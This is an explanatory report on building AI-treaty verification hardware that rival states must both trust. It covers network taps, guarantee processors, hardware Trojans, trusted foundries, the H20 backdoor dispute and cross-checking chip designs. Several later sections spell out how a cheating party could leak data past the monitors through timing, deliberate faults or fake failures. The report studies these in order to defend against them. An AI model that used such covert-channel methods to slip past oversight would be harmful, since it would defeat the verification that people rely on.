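# Who should manufacture AI treaty verification chips that rival states must both trust

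## What a verification chip does and how its maker could betray it

A verification chip records, hashes or checks the activity of AI hardware so that one state can tell whether another is keeping an agreement on AI. Researchers are designing such chips for agreements that states have not yet made. The chip would operate inside one state's data centres, and that state's rival would also have to trust it. Whoever manufactures the chip could alter it, so each government will suspect a chip made by the other.

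The prover is the state, together with its companies, whose AI hardware is under scrutiny. The verifier is the state or body that checks the prover's claims. Under some agreements, each state would be both prover and verifier, as Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford.

A state that limits its own AI development while a rival secretly continues could end up at a strategic disadvantage. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore expect that states may refuse limits if they cannot check that others observe them. Satellites can show a data centre and its power supply, but not what its computers calculate. A state could prove its compliance by handing over its models, code and data, but it would then give away what it most wants to protect. Hardware offers a middle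 way, because a device can process the sensitive data on site and pass on only a narrow result. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hardware mechanisms as one route to verification, alongside human audits and software records that are hard to falsify.

### Network taps and guarantee processors

Proposals for such hardware differ greatly in what the chip must do. One of the simpler proposals is a network tap, which copies data passing between AI servers so that it can be hashed or checked. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula derives from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different string, and in practice nobody can work back from the string to the data.

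*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) places a tap where a data centre connects to the outside world. The tap hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the original data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching data into a secure facility, where computers check it against the work the prover declared. If the prover has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges will expose it with a probability of about 96%, however much traffic there was. The tap also rewrites packet headers and evens out packet timing to stop the prover from hiding messages there, but it doesn't need to interpret what the AI system computed. The design uses FPGAs (chips whose logic a configuration file sets after manufacture) and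 ordinary optical parts, but nobody has yet tested the whole arrangement in hardware.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya goes further and wants the tap's logic to be fixed and as small as possible. An attacker can do very little with a chip that cannot run new programs.

A guarantee processor is a programmable verification chip that checks whether an accelerator (a chip specialised for AI calculations) follows agreed rules. The idea comes from three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. In Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the two chips share a tamper-proof enclosure, and the processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world.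 It reads the accelerator's inputs and outputs and signs statements with a private key, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. The parties can also program it to stop the accelerator if a rule is broken.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the verification processor needs general-purpose logic, encryption that does not leak through timing or power use, a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and a secure way to accept updates. Ideally, it could also double-check the work of one of the 192 computing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

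The more a treaty requires of its chips, the fewer manufacturers can make them. Generations of chip manufacturing, called process nodes, are named by a length such as 130 nm or 5 nm. Many countries can run mature nodes (28 nm and above), and a plain hashing circuit is small enough to suit them, although a tap on a single 100-gigabit link must process millions of packets a second. A guarantee processor that rechecks a modern accelerator's work with little power is likely to need a newer node, which only a handful of companies run.

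### From design to delivery

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip that leaks data, weakens the chip or disables it. Its designer usually makes it respond only to a very rare input, so that the chip behaves normally under test. An attacker has opportunities to add one, or to do equivalent damage by other means, at every stage from the chip's design to its installation in a data centre.

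In the first stage, design, engineers describe the chip's logic in a specialised language and usually buy some blocks ready-made. A dishonest designer, block supplier or maker of design software could add a function that the specification leaves out, or choose a method with a weakness that only they know. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) put such a weakness in two American encryption standards. The agency's guidance on threats to custom chips now includes a catalogue, dated 25 August 2026, of 18 categories of compromise, among them design requirements, design software and bought-in blocks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

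Software then turns the logic into a layout, the exact shape and position of every transistor and wire. Someone with access to the layout file could add or reconnect parts after reviewers have approved the logic. A mask shop then uses the layout to make the mask set, the patterned plates the foundry uses to print the chips. An altered plate changes every chip printed with it.

The foundry next builds the transistors, a stage called the front end of line. This includes doping, which adds traces of other elements to the silicon to set its electrical behaviour. Altered doping can make a transistor malfunction while its shape still matches the layout, and Cankaya calls such changes nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In the back end of line, the foundry adds the metal wiring, where a changed connection could bypass a check or carry a secret to a part of the chip that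 should not have it.

At wafer test, a machine touches each chip with fine probes and sorts the working ones from the failures. The test program shows whether a chip does what its designers intended, but not whether it does anything else. A dishonest tester could also pass altered chips. For this reason, *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, classes testing as a stage that buyers must secure.

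Next, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into separate pieces, called dies, and seals each in a case with electrical contacts. The plant could substitute a different die for the one that passed the test. The finished chip then goes through final test. *Cracking the Chip*, a paper on supply chain threats, warns that the test routines used at this stage could copy data out of the chip.

Someone must then load the secret keys that the chip will use to sign its reports. On Nvidia's H100 accelerator, the keys are fused into the chip at manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Anyone who keeps a copy of a key can issue false reports that look genuine, without altering any circuit. Finally, during shipping, a thief or an intelligence service could swap devices, tamper with them or divert them to a secret data centre.

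Some of these opportunities are more dangerous than others. Rekhi and colleagues rank the threat of Trojans on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the designer, integrator and manufacturer all work together. Without the manufacturer the threat falls to 8, and without the designer it falls to 6. The scores only rank the threats and don't measure them. The designer matters more because it knows the chip's internals and can choose a trigger that no test will hit, while a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where it is easier to find. Doping attacks weaken that argument, since they add no circuitry.

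For a treaty chip, the FlexHEG reports propose that both sides develop or review the design in the open, with a justification for each choice. Both sides could then examine the design as closely as they like, which makes it harder for a designer to cheat. They can't examine a finished chip in the same way, so the factory and the steps after it attract much of the remaining suspicion.

### Two opposite fears

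The prover fears that the chip will pass the prover's secrets to the verifier or let the verifier switch off the prover's hardware, while the verifier fears that the prover can make the chip report falsely. Petrie and Aarne's design goals cover both fears. They require that the device contain no backdoor for surveillance or control, and no intentional flaw that insiders could use to get around the rules.

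Suppose states A and B agree to train no AI model above a certain amount of computation, and a chip in B's data centre counts the computation. If A's foundry made the chip, A will believe the count, but B cannot rule out that the chip also leaks B's model or would halt the whole cluster on a signal from A. If B's foundry made it, B need not worry about its secrets, but A cannot rule out that the chip will sign a figure below the limit whatever the cluster does. The same holds in reverse for the chips in A's data centres. A chip made by either state reassures only that state, so each government would like to make every chip itself.

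How serious each fear is depends on what the chip does. A tap that sends out only hashes offers little opportunity for spying, because the prover holds the same data and can check the hashes that left the building against its own. A guarantee processor has access to far more. It may also be designed to stop the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could block the chip if the owner fails to install regular firmware updates, for instance every three months. A hidden flaw in such a mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways, and Aarne and Petrie conclude that neither bloc could safely rely on the other for the guarantee processors in its own hardware.

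### Covert adversaries

No factory can prove that a chip contains nothing hidden. The case for going ahead anyway rests on an assumption about how states behave. A covert adversary, a term from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, is a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies the term to rival nations under an agreement to restrain AI development. Cankaya puts the condition for deterrence as a simple inequality:

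probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

If a state would lose three times as much by being caught as it hopes to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above one third should deter it, so inspectors need not examine every chip. Aarne and Petrie propose to test about one finished device in a thousand thoroughly. If a fraction *p* of all devices is tested and *n* devices in total are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the proposed rate, that chance is about 10% for a hundred compromised devices, 63% for a thousand and more than 99% for five thousand. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises an altered chip when it tests one, which is harder than getting one into the sample.

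Random inspection protects the verifier better than the prover. To hide a large training run, a prover would have to compromise many chips, and each one adds to the risk of discovery. But a verifier may need only one compromised device to steal a model, as Aarne and Petrie point out, and a sample of one in a thousand will almost certainly miss it. Inspection is even less likely to deter a verifier from building in a remote off switch, because a state that shuts down its rival's data centres at the start of a war does not mind being found out. The prover will therefore look for an arrangement in which the verifier never had the chance to alter the chip, or in which an altered chip cannot send or receive signals.

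Deterrence also suffers when a cheater can blame a malfunction. A hash mismatch may be caused by fraud, a stray particle that flipped a bit, or a software error. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch until they can tell malice from accident. He also warns that an attacker could practice on copies of the equipment and use only a method that has proved reliable.

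### Mutual trust, unilateral trust and the questions that follow

Mutual trust means that both sides trust the same device, while unilateral trust means that only the device's owner needs to trust it. The FlexHEG reports aim for mutual trust in most of their versions, through an open design and supervised production. Cankaya thinks researchers should give up on mutual trust for complex processors. In his scheme, a state never trusts a chip that it did not fabricate and assemble at home, even after inspection. Each side's chips check the results of the other's, and the only shared parts are simple optical ones, such as a fibre splitter, that both sides can examine under a microscope.

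Ilhan, Withers and colleagues take a middle position in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026). They surveyed the known countermeasures and found none sufficient alone, but argue for several layers of protection, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. Their finding counts against any plan that relies on one safeguard, but it does not show that a combination would fail for a chip as small as a tap.

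Unilateral trust does not make the choice of factory go away. Each side still needs a chip from a factory that it trusts, and a state without a suitable factory has to rely on someone else's. Four questions apply to every arrangement, whichever kind of trust it seeks:

- Who could alter the chip? The answer depends on which party has access at each step, and on whether it would need an accomplice at another.
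- Who could notice? A change matters less if the other side can find it by testing samples or by comparing the chip's output with its own calculation.
- Who holds the chip's secrets? Faultless silicon is no protection if a rival has a copy of the signing key.
- How soon could the chips be ready, and at what cost? Cankaya wants deployment within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. By contrast, Petrie and Aarne estimate that guarantee processors built into new accelerators would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware at the frontier of AI development, counted from the day the manufacturer starts work.

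## National trusted foundries

A state that distrusts a rival's factory can make its verification chips in one of its own. It then has less need to search the finished chips for Trojans, because the rival had no ready opportunity to add them. Baker and colleagues list using a designer and foundry that the verifier trusts as one way to secure verification hardware, and say the US Department of Defense's Trusted Foundry programme may already provide this.

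The main argument for home production is that the alternatives are difficult. A verifier that distrusts the factory could delayer a random sample of chips (remove their layers one by one and image each), check that the circuit matches the declared design, or oversee manufacturing. Baker and colleagues describe all of these as challenging or ambitious. Inspection might still miss altered doping, which a state has much less reason to fear in its own factory. A trusted designer also matters, because chip designers usually have the authority to sign firmware updates, and a hostile one could corrupt a sound chip long after delivery.

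A government can also make the chips at home without anyone else's consent. It can start before a treaty exists, without inspectors or a shared factory, and it can use companies that already make chips for its armed forces.

### The US Trusted Foundry programme

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a US defence department agency, runs the programme and accredits suppliers. In DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, "trusted" describes confidence gained by assessing the people and processes that design, manufacture and distribute a component. Suppliers must keep an assured chain of custody, with someone accountable in charge of the chip at every step. They must also prevent tampering, guard against interruptions in supply, and protect chips from outsiders trying to reverse-engineer them or find weaknesses.

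US Department of Defense Instruction 5200.44 requires chips in mission-critical systems to come from an accredited supplier if they are designed, made or tailored for a specific military use. A verification chip would also be custom-made, but the rule would not apply to it without a decision to include it.

DMEA accredits each type of work separately, including design, mask-making, fabrication, packaging and test, so one chip may pass through several companies. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists General Dynamics for design in Minnesota, GlobalFoundries for masks and fabrication in Vermont, and DPA Components for packaging and test in California. A chip made by these three companies would stay within the programme from layout to final test, but it would cross the country between them, and a gap in custody in transit could undo the precautions at the plants.

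The Trusted Foundry Program grew from 49 accredited suppliers in early 2017, according to its website, to 83 American firms by September 2024, according to Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms*. Newer members include GlobalFoundries' advanced plant in Malta, New York (Silicon Semiconductor, *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries*), and an onsemi plant in East Fishkill, New York, which joined in October 2024 (I-Connect007, *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense*, 2024). In March 2026 DMEA was still accrediting suppliers, and the rule on custom military chips still applied.

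Jazz Semiconductor Trusted Foundry, one of the accredited companies, advertises processes from 500 nm down to 45 nm in its Display Week trade-show entry, *JSTF*. That range would suit a network tap better than a guarantee processor. DMEA says it can also arrange leading-edge production, including runs in which several designs share a wafer.

The programme exists to serve government customers, whose orders are typically small. Orders for network taps at the edge of each data centre might be similarly small, but a guarantee processor for every accelerator would require far larger ones. Chinese companies alone had ordered about two million of Nvidia's H200 accelerators for 2026, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). DMEA's contracts also allow for high-volume production, but making two million devices would be very different from supplying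 a weapons programme.

Accreditation also does not involve testing the chips themselves, so a spy on the staff of an accredited plant could still alter one. But the home government can vet the staff, search the plant and prosecute the culprit, which it could not do abroad.

### What accreditation is worth to a rival

Accreditation does not reassure a government that suspects the accreditor. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which a state coordinates its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users against a foreign verifier. Buyers ordinarily trust at least one of those parties, but in these cases the verifier cannot trust any of them. To China, the Pentagon's approval of a plant would suggest unusually close ties between the two. Even thorough checks by DMEA would not help, because China's worry is that the US government itself would order the chips altered.

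The programme's secrecy makes this worse, because accredited suppliers must stop outsiders from examining how a chip works and where it is vulnerable. Chinese engineers would want to examine both before they let the chip into a data centre. Washington could lift that restriction for a treaty chip and publish the design, but letting Chinese inspectors watch production would be harder in a plant that also makes secret military parts.

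The United States would see the same defect in a Chinese trusted foundry. Neither government has had to evaluate a real verification chip, but each has stated its views on the other country's ordinary chips.

### China and the H20

Nvidia developed the H20, an AI accelerator, for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export rules in late 2023. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over "backdoor security risks" in the chip.

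TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes a Chinese regulator's allegations that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had come to light, and that American AI experts had revealed mature technology in them for tracking, location and remote shutdown. The regulator ordered Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that such a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

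The regulator cited as evidence the unnamed experts and US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require companies to build location verification into chips before exporting them. But a bill about future exports is not evidence of what is in the circuits of a chip already on sale, and the quoted statement identified no flaw in the H20 that anyone could look for.

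An Nvidia spokesperson told a Chinese newspaper that the chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that a hidden switch would help hackers. Its example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers then found fundamental flaws in it. Nvidia was explaining why no sensible company would build a backdoor, but a Chinese official could just as well read the example as proof that the US government once wanted one.

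The post recommends independent validation but includes no test results. *People's Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Sun's *Nvidia H20 chips face security concerns in China says state media*. It is hard to say what would have met that demand. To prove the regulator wrong, Nvidia would have had to account for the whole chip, because one working backdoor anywhere in it would have proved the regulator right.

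China had other reasons to discourage the purchase. Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025) reported that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly. According to BGR, observers variously attributed Beijing's restrictions on imports of the more powerful H200 in early 2026 to security, support for domestic chipmakers and trade bargaining. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of how much Chinese officials feared a backdoor. But it does show how easily a government that had tired of an AI agreement could claim that a verification chip had one. The other side would have no quick way to refute the claim.

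The dispute would be even harder to resolve for a treaty chip, because some of the functions that alarmed the regulator might be included deliberately, such as a guarantee processor's ability to stop the accelerator. Nvidia has objected that kill switches create a single point of failure beyond the user's control, and that objection would apply to the guarantee processor even if both governments had agreed to it.

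Moving the work to a third country does not by itself remove the suspicion. Nvidia's H200s are assembled in Taiwan, but the Trump administration requires those bound for China to pass through the United States so it can collect a 25% tariff, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). A wary buyer would notice that this detour puts each chip within the US government's reach just before delivery.

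### China's domestic alternative

After the summons, Chinese authorities sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cites people familiar with the advice, who said it was strongest against using the chip for government and national security work. In early 2026, officials limited H200 purchases to special circumstances such as university research. They had also considered requiring AI developers to buy a share of their chips from Chinese manufacturers.

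Like the Pentagon's rule, these measures push sensitive work towards domestic chips. But the notices steer buyers away from a foreign product, whereas DMEA examines each domestic supplier and specifies which kinds of work it may do. A policy of buying Chinese chips would keep an American factory out of the supply chain, but would not by itself show that the Chinese factory, its mask shop and its packaging plant were secure.

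Chinese companies, including the foundry SMIC, could make network taps. Guarantee processors would be harder to make. China has struggled to develop powerful chips, and SemiAnalysis analyst Ray Wang estimated that about 60% of the country's leading AI models depend on Nvidia hardware. Chinese chipmakers planned to raise output by 200% in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by BGR, but a guarantee processor on an advanced node would probably compete with AI accelerators for the same production lines.

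### The US ban on Chinese chips

Section 5949 of the US defence authorisation act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronic products or services that include chips from SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026). The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027, with limited exceptions.

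In February 2026, the Federal Acquisition Regulatory (FAR) Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, published its plan for carrying out the ban. According to its *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), adversaries have many opportunities to introduce hardware backdoors and malicious firmware during production, and the risks become much harder to find and reduce once a chip is inside a larger product. Both statements are reasonable and match what engineers say about hardware Trojans, but the council's account of why the ban is needed cites no instance in which one of the three companies tampered with a chip.

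For critical systems, the ban also covers equipment that merely uses a product containing a banned chip. For example, an agency could not buy a ground station for such a system if the drone it controlled contained a banned chip. The ban applies to even very small purchases. Suppliers must make reasonable inquiries about where their chips come from, certify the result, and report any banned chip within 72 hours of finding it. But agencies may keep equipment they already own, and commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until December 2028.

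This law bans chips based on who made them, regardless of what a laboratory finds inside. That is a bad sign for any plan in which American inspectors test a few Chinese verification chips and approve the rest. Once the ban is in force, a US agency would need an exception or a waiver to buy a verification module containing an SMIC chip. The law might not apply if China bought and owned the module and American officials only read its reports, but the officials would have the same reasons to doubt those reports.

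Both governments acted on the possibility of a backdoor without publicly giving an example of one. Secret evidence may exist, but the caution makes sense even without it, because a government that waits for proof may get it only after the damage is done. The same caution means that a clean record would not be enough to make a national foundry acceptable to the other side.

Both governments were stricter about their own official work than about private use. China still allowed some H200 imports, and section 5949 leaves private buyers free to choose. But both would surely apply the stricter standard to a device that reads an AI company's most valuable models or reports on whether a rival is keeping a treaty, even if the device sits in the company's own data centre.

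### Where a home-made chip is enough

A national foundry solves the problem for equipment that only its own government relies on. Suppose the verifier uses computers in its own capital to compare hashes from a tap with earlier records. The prover has no reason to care who made those computers, since they hold nothing it wants to hide. The prover can likewise use domestically made chips to run its own check of the hashes the tap sends.

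Baker and colleagues consider hardware that the verifier operates generally easier to secure. The verifier can buy from suppliers it trusts, and it can run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers to expose a backdoor that acts in only one device. It can also control what data reaches the device, which makes a hidden trigger harder to set off.

Both states must trust a verification chip installed in a rival's data centre, and no national accreditation can secure that trust. National foundries could still supply the parts for such a device if it combined chips from both states, or if each state's factories made some of the layers of a single chip.

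## One chip from each side, checked against the other

Two rival states could each make a verification chip at home and install it alongside the other's in the same data centre. The chips would process the same data, and each government would rely only on its own chip. Neither would have to convince the other that its factory can be trusted.

The fullest statement of this approach is Cankaya's working paper of 23 June 2026, which he calls a draft and asks readers to correct.

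### The case against a shared chip

Cankaya argues that inspectors cannot prove that a complex chip contains nothing harmful, because a capable intelligence service may use a trick they have not thought of, such as altered doping. Even if the main processor were trustworthy, both sides would also have to trust the elaborate signal processor that a network tap's transceiver needs to turn incoming light into bits. He writes that securing such a part takes years and expensive infrastructure even when only one government has to trust it.

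He thinks security features in commercial chips don't help, because they depend on the supplier, and a state is unlikely to trust foreign companies to resist their own governments. His deadline of weeks or months also leaves little time to develop a new chip and negotiate its design.

Some of these difficulties also affect the chips that each side makes for itself. A government that strictly followed Cankaya's rule of trusting only home-made chips would also need home-made transceivers, which he says take years to secure. His plan to use off-the-shelf parts within months works only for parts that nobody has to trust.

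### Three decades of nuclear electronics

Cankaya also cites a precedent from nuclear warhead inspections. Inspectors can confirm that an object is a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the raw measurements would reveal its design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on information barriers, devices that analyse the measurements and display only a pass or a fail. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* presents a prototype with a vintage processor and explains that the host and the inspector must both trust the same device. The host fears a leak and the inspector fears a false pass, much like the prover and the verifier in an AI treaty.

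According to Cankaya, three decades of this work failed to produce mutually trusted electronics more complex than an extremely minimal custom chip. He quotes "one review" as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system, but his link leads to a research paper, not a review: *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016). The paper proposes a way to protect a warhead's secrets without relying on electronics or software, so Kemp and colleagues had a reason to stress the weaknesses of electronics. Even if no method was accepted in 2016, one could still emerge later.

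*An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) describes that work as a 30-year effort that is still ongoing. *FPGA Authentication Methods*, a report by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, says that winning the other party's trust is one of the greatest challenges designers face. Those two laboratories belong to allies, so rivals would presumably find it harder.

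*Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, Sandia, 2019) explains how two states could inspect custom equipment throughout its development. They would first agree on a complete list of functions. Inspectors would then compare the circuit diagram with that list, the list of connections with the diagram, and the board layout with the list of connections, checking each time for missing or extra functions. Brotz called these comparison methods "a research need" and wrote that in many cases the tools were still being studied or did not exist. Sandia was still developing a reprogrammable information barrier four years later, according to *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023).

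Researchers have made more progress with simple devices. Cankaya lists two information barriers. CIVET runs jointly developed software on hardware simple enough to inspect, and TRIS uses custom hardware that performs one operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. The electronics actually used under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia were simpler still. Inspectors were allowed only basic neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object contained no nuclear material. The two sides tested that the counters worked but did little to check them for tampering. They could accept that risk because a neutron count reveals very little.

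Other researchers avoided electronics. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated non-electronic detectors that can confirm two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. Cankaya uses simple optical parts for similar reasons.

It is therefore fairer to call the nuclear research unfinished than failed, but thirty years without an accepted method is a bad sign for any plan that needs a complex shared processor soon. The outlook is better for a small hashing circuit, which might fall under Cankaya's exception for minimal chips. His alternative, using one chip from each side, needs separate evidence because the nuclear researchers were mostly trying to build one device for both sides.

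### How the chips check each other

Cankaya and colleagues arranged their network tap so that neither side has to trust the other's processors:

1. The verifier's chip receives the traffic that crosses the boundary, and the prover keeps its own copy.
2. The verifier's chip hashes the traffic in groups of packets and sends the hashes out along a dedicated fibre.
3. An optical splitter on that fibre divides the light and gives the prover an identical copy of everything the chip emits. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If the chip has sent anything else, the two will not match.
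4. A gateway that the prover runs converts the light into an electrical signal and back into light, and sends it on with new timing. This removes messages that the chip may have hidden in the timing or in the light itself, for example in small shifts of wavelength.
5. The verifier has no reason to trust the gateway, so a second splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the verifier's chip, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.
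6. Each side records the time at which the hashes arrive. The chip sends no timestamps, because it could hide information in their last digits.

A Trojan in the verifier's chip could read all the traffic, which is usually unencrypted at that point, but would have great difficulty sending any of it out. The verifier's protection is less complete. If the prover cut the link, the verifier would notice the missing hashes. If the gateway altered the hashes, the verifier's chip would detect the change but would need a way to alert the verifier from inside the prover's building. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the open problems.

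The two sides also have to share random numbers. Some packet header fields need unpredictable values to prevent outsiders from hijacking connections, but whoever chose those values could hide messages in them. Each side's device therefore commits to a secret number before either reveals its own. The tap then combines the two numbers using XOR, which gives a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 elsewhere, so the result is random if either number is.

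Even a correct hash can reveal a very short text, because the verifier can hash every likely text in advance and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second. In a month, that attacker could recover a passage of up to about seven tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. To prevent this, they suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or having each hash cover many packets.

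Cankaya proposes checking the challenged data in an isolated room inside the prover's data centre, with at least three computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each computer receives the same inputs, repeats the declared AI computation and outputs a verdict. Nothing leaves the room unless the verdicts agree.

Repeating AI work takes fast chips, which few countries can make. Cankaya proposes that each side use a small trusted computer to supervise a fast, untrusted accelerator. The small computer passes on the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed result, so a compromised accelerator can't simply copy it. A state would then need to manufacture only the small computer at home. He cites TrustGuard, a research design in which a small device checks a processor's results before releasing them. Its prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware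 description code.

Comparison works only if honest computers produce identical results. Hashing always does, but AI calculations may not, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. The prover would have to record details such as the type of hardware, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. One commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that this would force companies to freeze their software or endlessly recheck it. Cankaya replied that common software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them.

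Until replay is exact, a cheating prover can hide messages in the small differences that the verifier has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A second hashing chip would not help, because both chips would correctly hash the doctored output.

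### What both sides still have to inspect

The shared optical parts contain no logic. The simplest splitter is a set of optical fibres with their glass cores fused together. A one-way link can use a sender with a laser but no light detector, and a receiver with a detector but no laser. If a thorough examination would destroy a part, Cankaya wants that part to be quick to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory without warning.

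It matters much less who makes the splitters than who makes the chips, because splitters are easier to inspect. An inspector only needs to establish that a splitter contains no circuitry, but has to decide whether every part of a chip belongs there and behaves as its shape suggests.

Enclosures are harder. They must stop the prover from running a cable around the tap or sending data out by radio, sound or the power supply. Standards exist for secure rooms, but Cankaya knows of no established way to protect data centres like this on a large scale. Manufacturers make the best power-line filters in small numbers, mostly assembling and testing them by hand. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden channels below a few kilobits a second would be much easier than eliminating them. That limit may be enough for the prover's servers. A leak of even a few bits could matter in the room where the verifier's computer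 handles the prover's models, but the equipment there might fill only three racks, which would be easier to guard.

The verifier's chip also stays in the prover's building while in use. Brotz treats treaty equipment as belonging to the last party that had sole control of it, regardless of who made it. By that standard, an American chip left alone with Chinese technicians overnight would count as Chinese. Cankaya therefore assumes constant monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards, but leaves open how to install and power the devices securely.

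Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that requires more mutual trust. It would combine narrow-purpose hardware in ordinary data centres with a special data centre that both sides have verified, where computers would process sensitive information without revealing it. They think states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### Two processors in one enclosure

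Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar arrangement for guarantee processors, in case countries struggle to collaborate on one design. Everything would pass through two processors with the same specification, one designed and manufactured by each bloc. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. A backdoor in one processor would then be of little use without a matching one in the other. As an illustration, they suggest that the security measures might cost 10% as much as the AI chip instead of 5%, which they don't think rules out the idea. They leave the details of connecting the two processors to later work.

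Both blocs depend on the circuit that compares the two outputs. An owner who could reach it might make it accept the friendly processor's output and ignore the other. Guards could not watch a device on every AI chip, so Aarne and Petrie still require an enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps made of several layers, each from a different bloc. In Cankaya's system, each side compares the outputs on its own equipment, and guards protect a building or a room instead of each chip.

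Aarne and Petrie also propose that each bloc make the enclosures for the other's AI chips. Each bloc would then want to build enclosures that the other could not open.

The paired processors do not fully remove the danger that one bloc could restrict the other's chips. A mismatch locks the device, so either processor could stop the AI chip by outputting a wrong result. Each of China's accelerators would carry an American-made part that could halt it, which is close to what China's regulator said it feared in the H20. In Cankaya's system, a mismatch delays a report while the data centre keeps working. However, his tap could also interrupt ordinary traffic, because the part that rewrites packet headers sits in the traffic's path.

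### Deliberate faults and false alarms

A rigged computer can leak information through the rule that a disagreement blocks release. Suppose the verifier's computer in the isolated room is rigged to reveal one bit of a secret. It gives the correct verdict if the bit is 0 and a wrong one if the bit is 1. The verifier outside learns the bit from whether a report arrives.

Cankaya says each event leaks one bit and proposes an agreed limit on faults. The limit would have to be low, because the choice of which check to spoil also carries information. A single fault among a thousand checks can convey about ten bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). At that rate, 26 faults would reveal a 256-bit encryption key, although leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 800 billion faults.

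The prover can use fake breakdowns in the same way. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. The prover could send out roughly a kilobit a day, without raising the failure rate, by choosing where each response breaks off. They suggest screening for suspicious failure rates or adding random fake failures to drown out the message.

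Any limit on faults must allow for honest errors, so a cheater can pass off deliberate faults as honest ones by staying under the limit. And when the two chips disagree, nothing shows which one is wrong. The third computer in Cankaya's isolated room could break the tie, but the two sides would first have to agree on a maker they both accept as independent.

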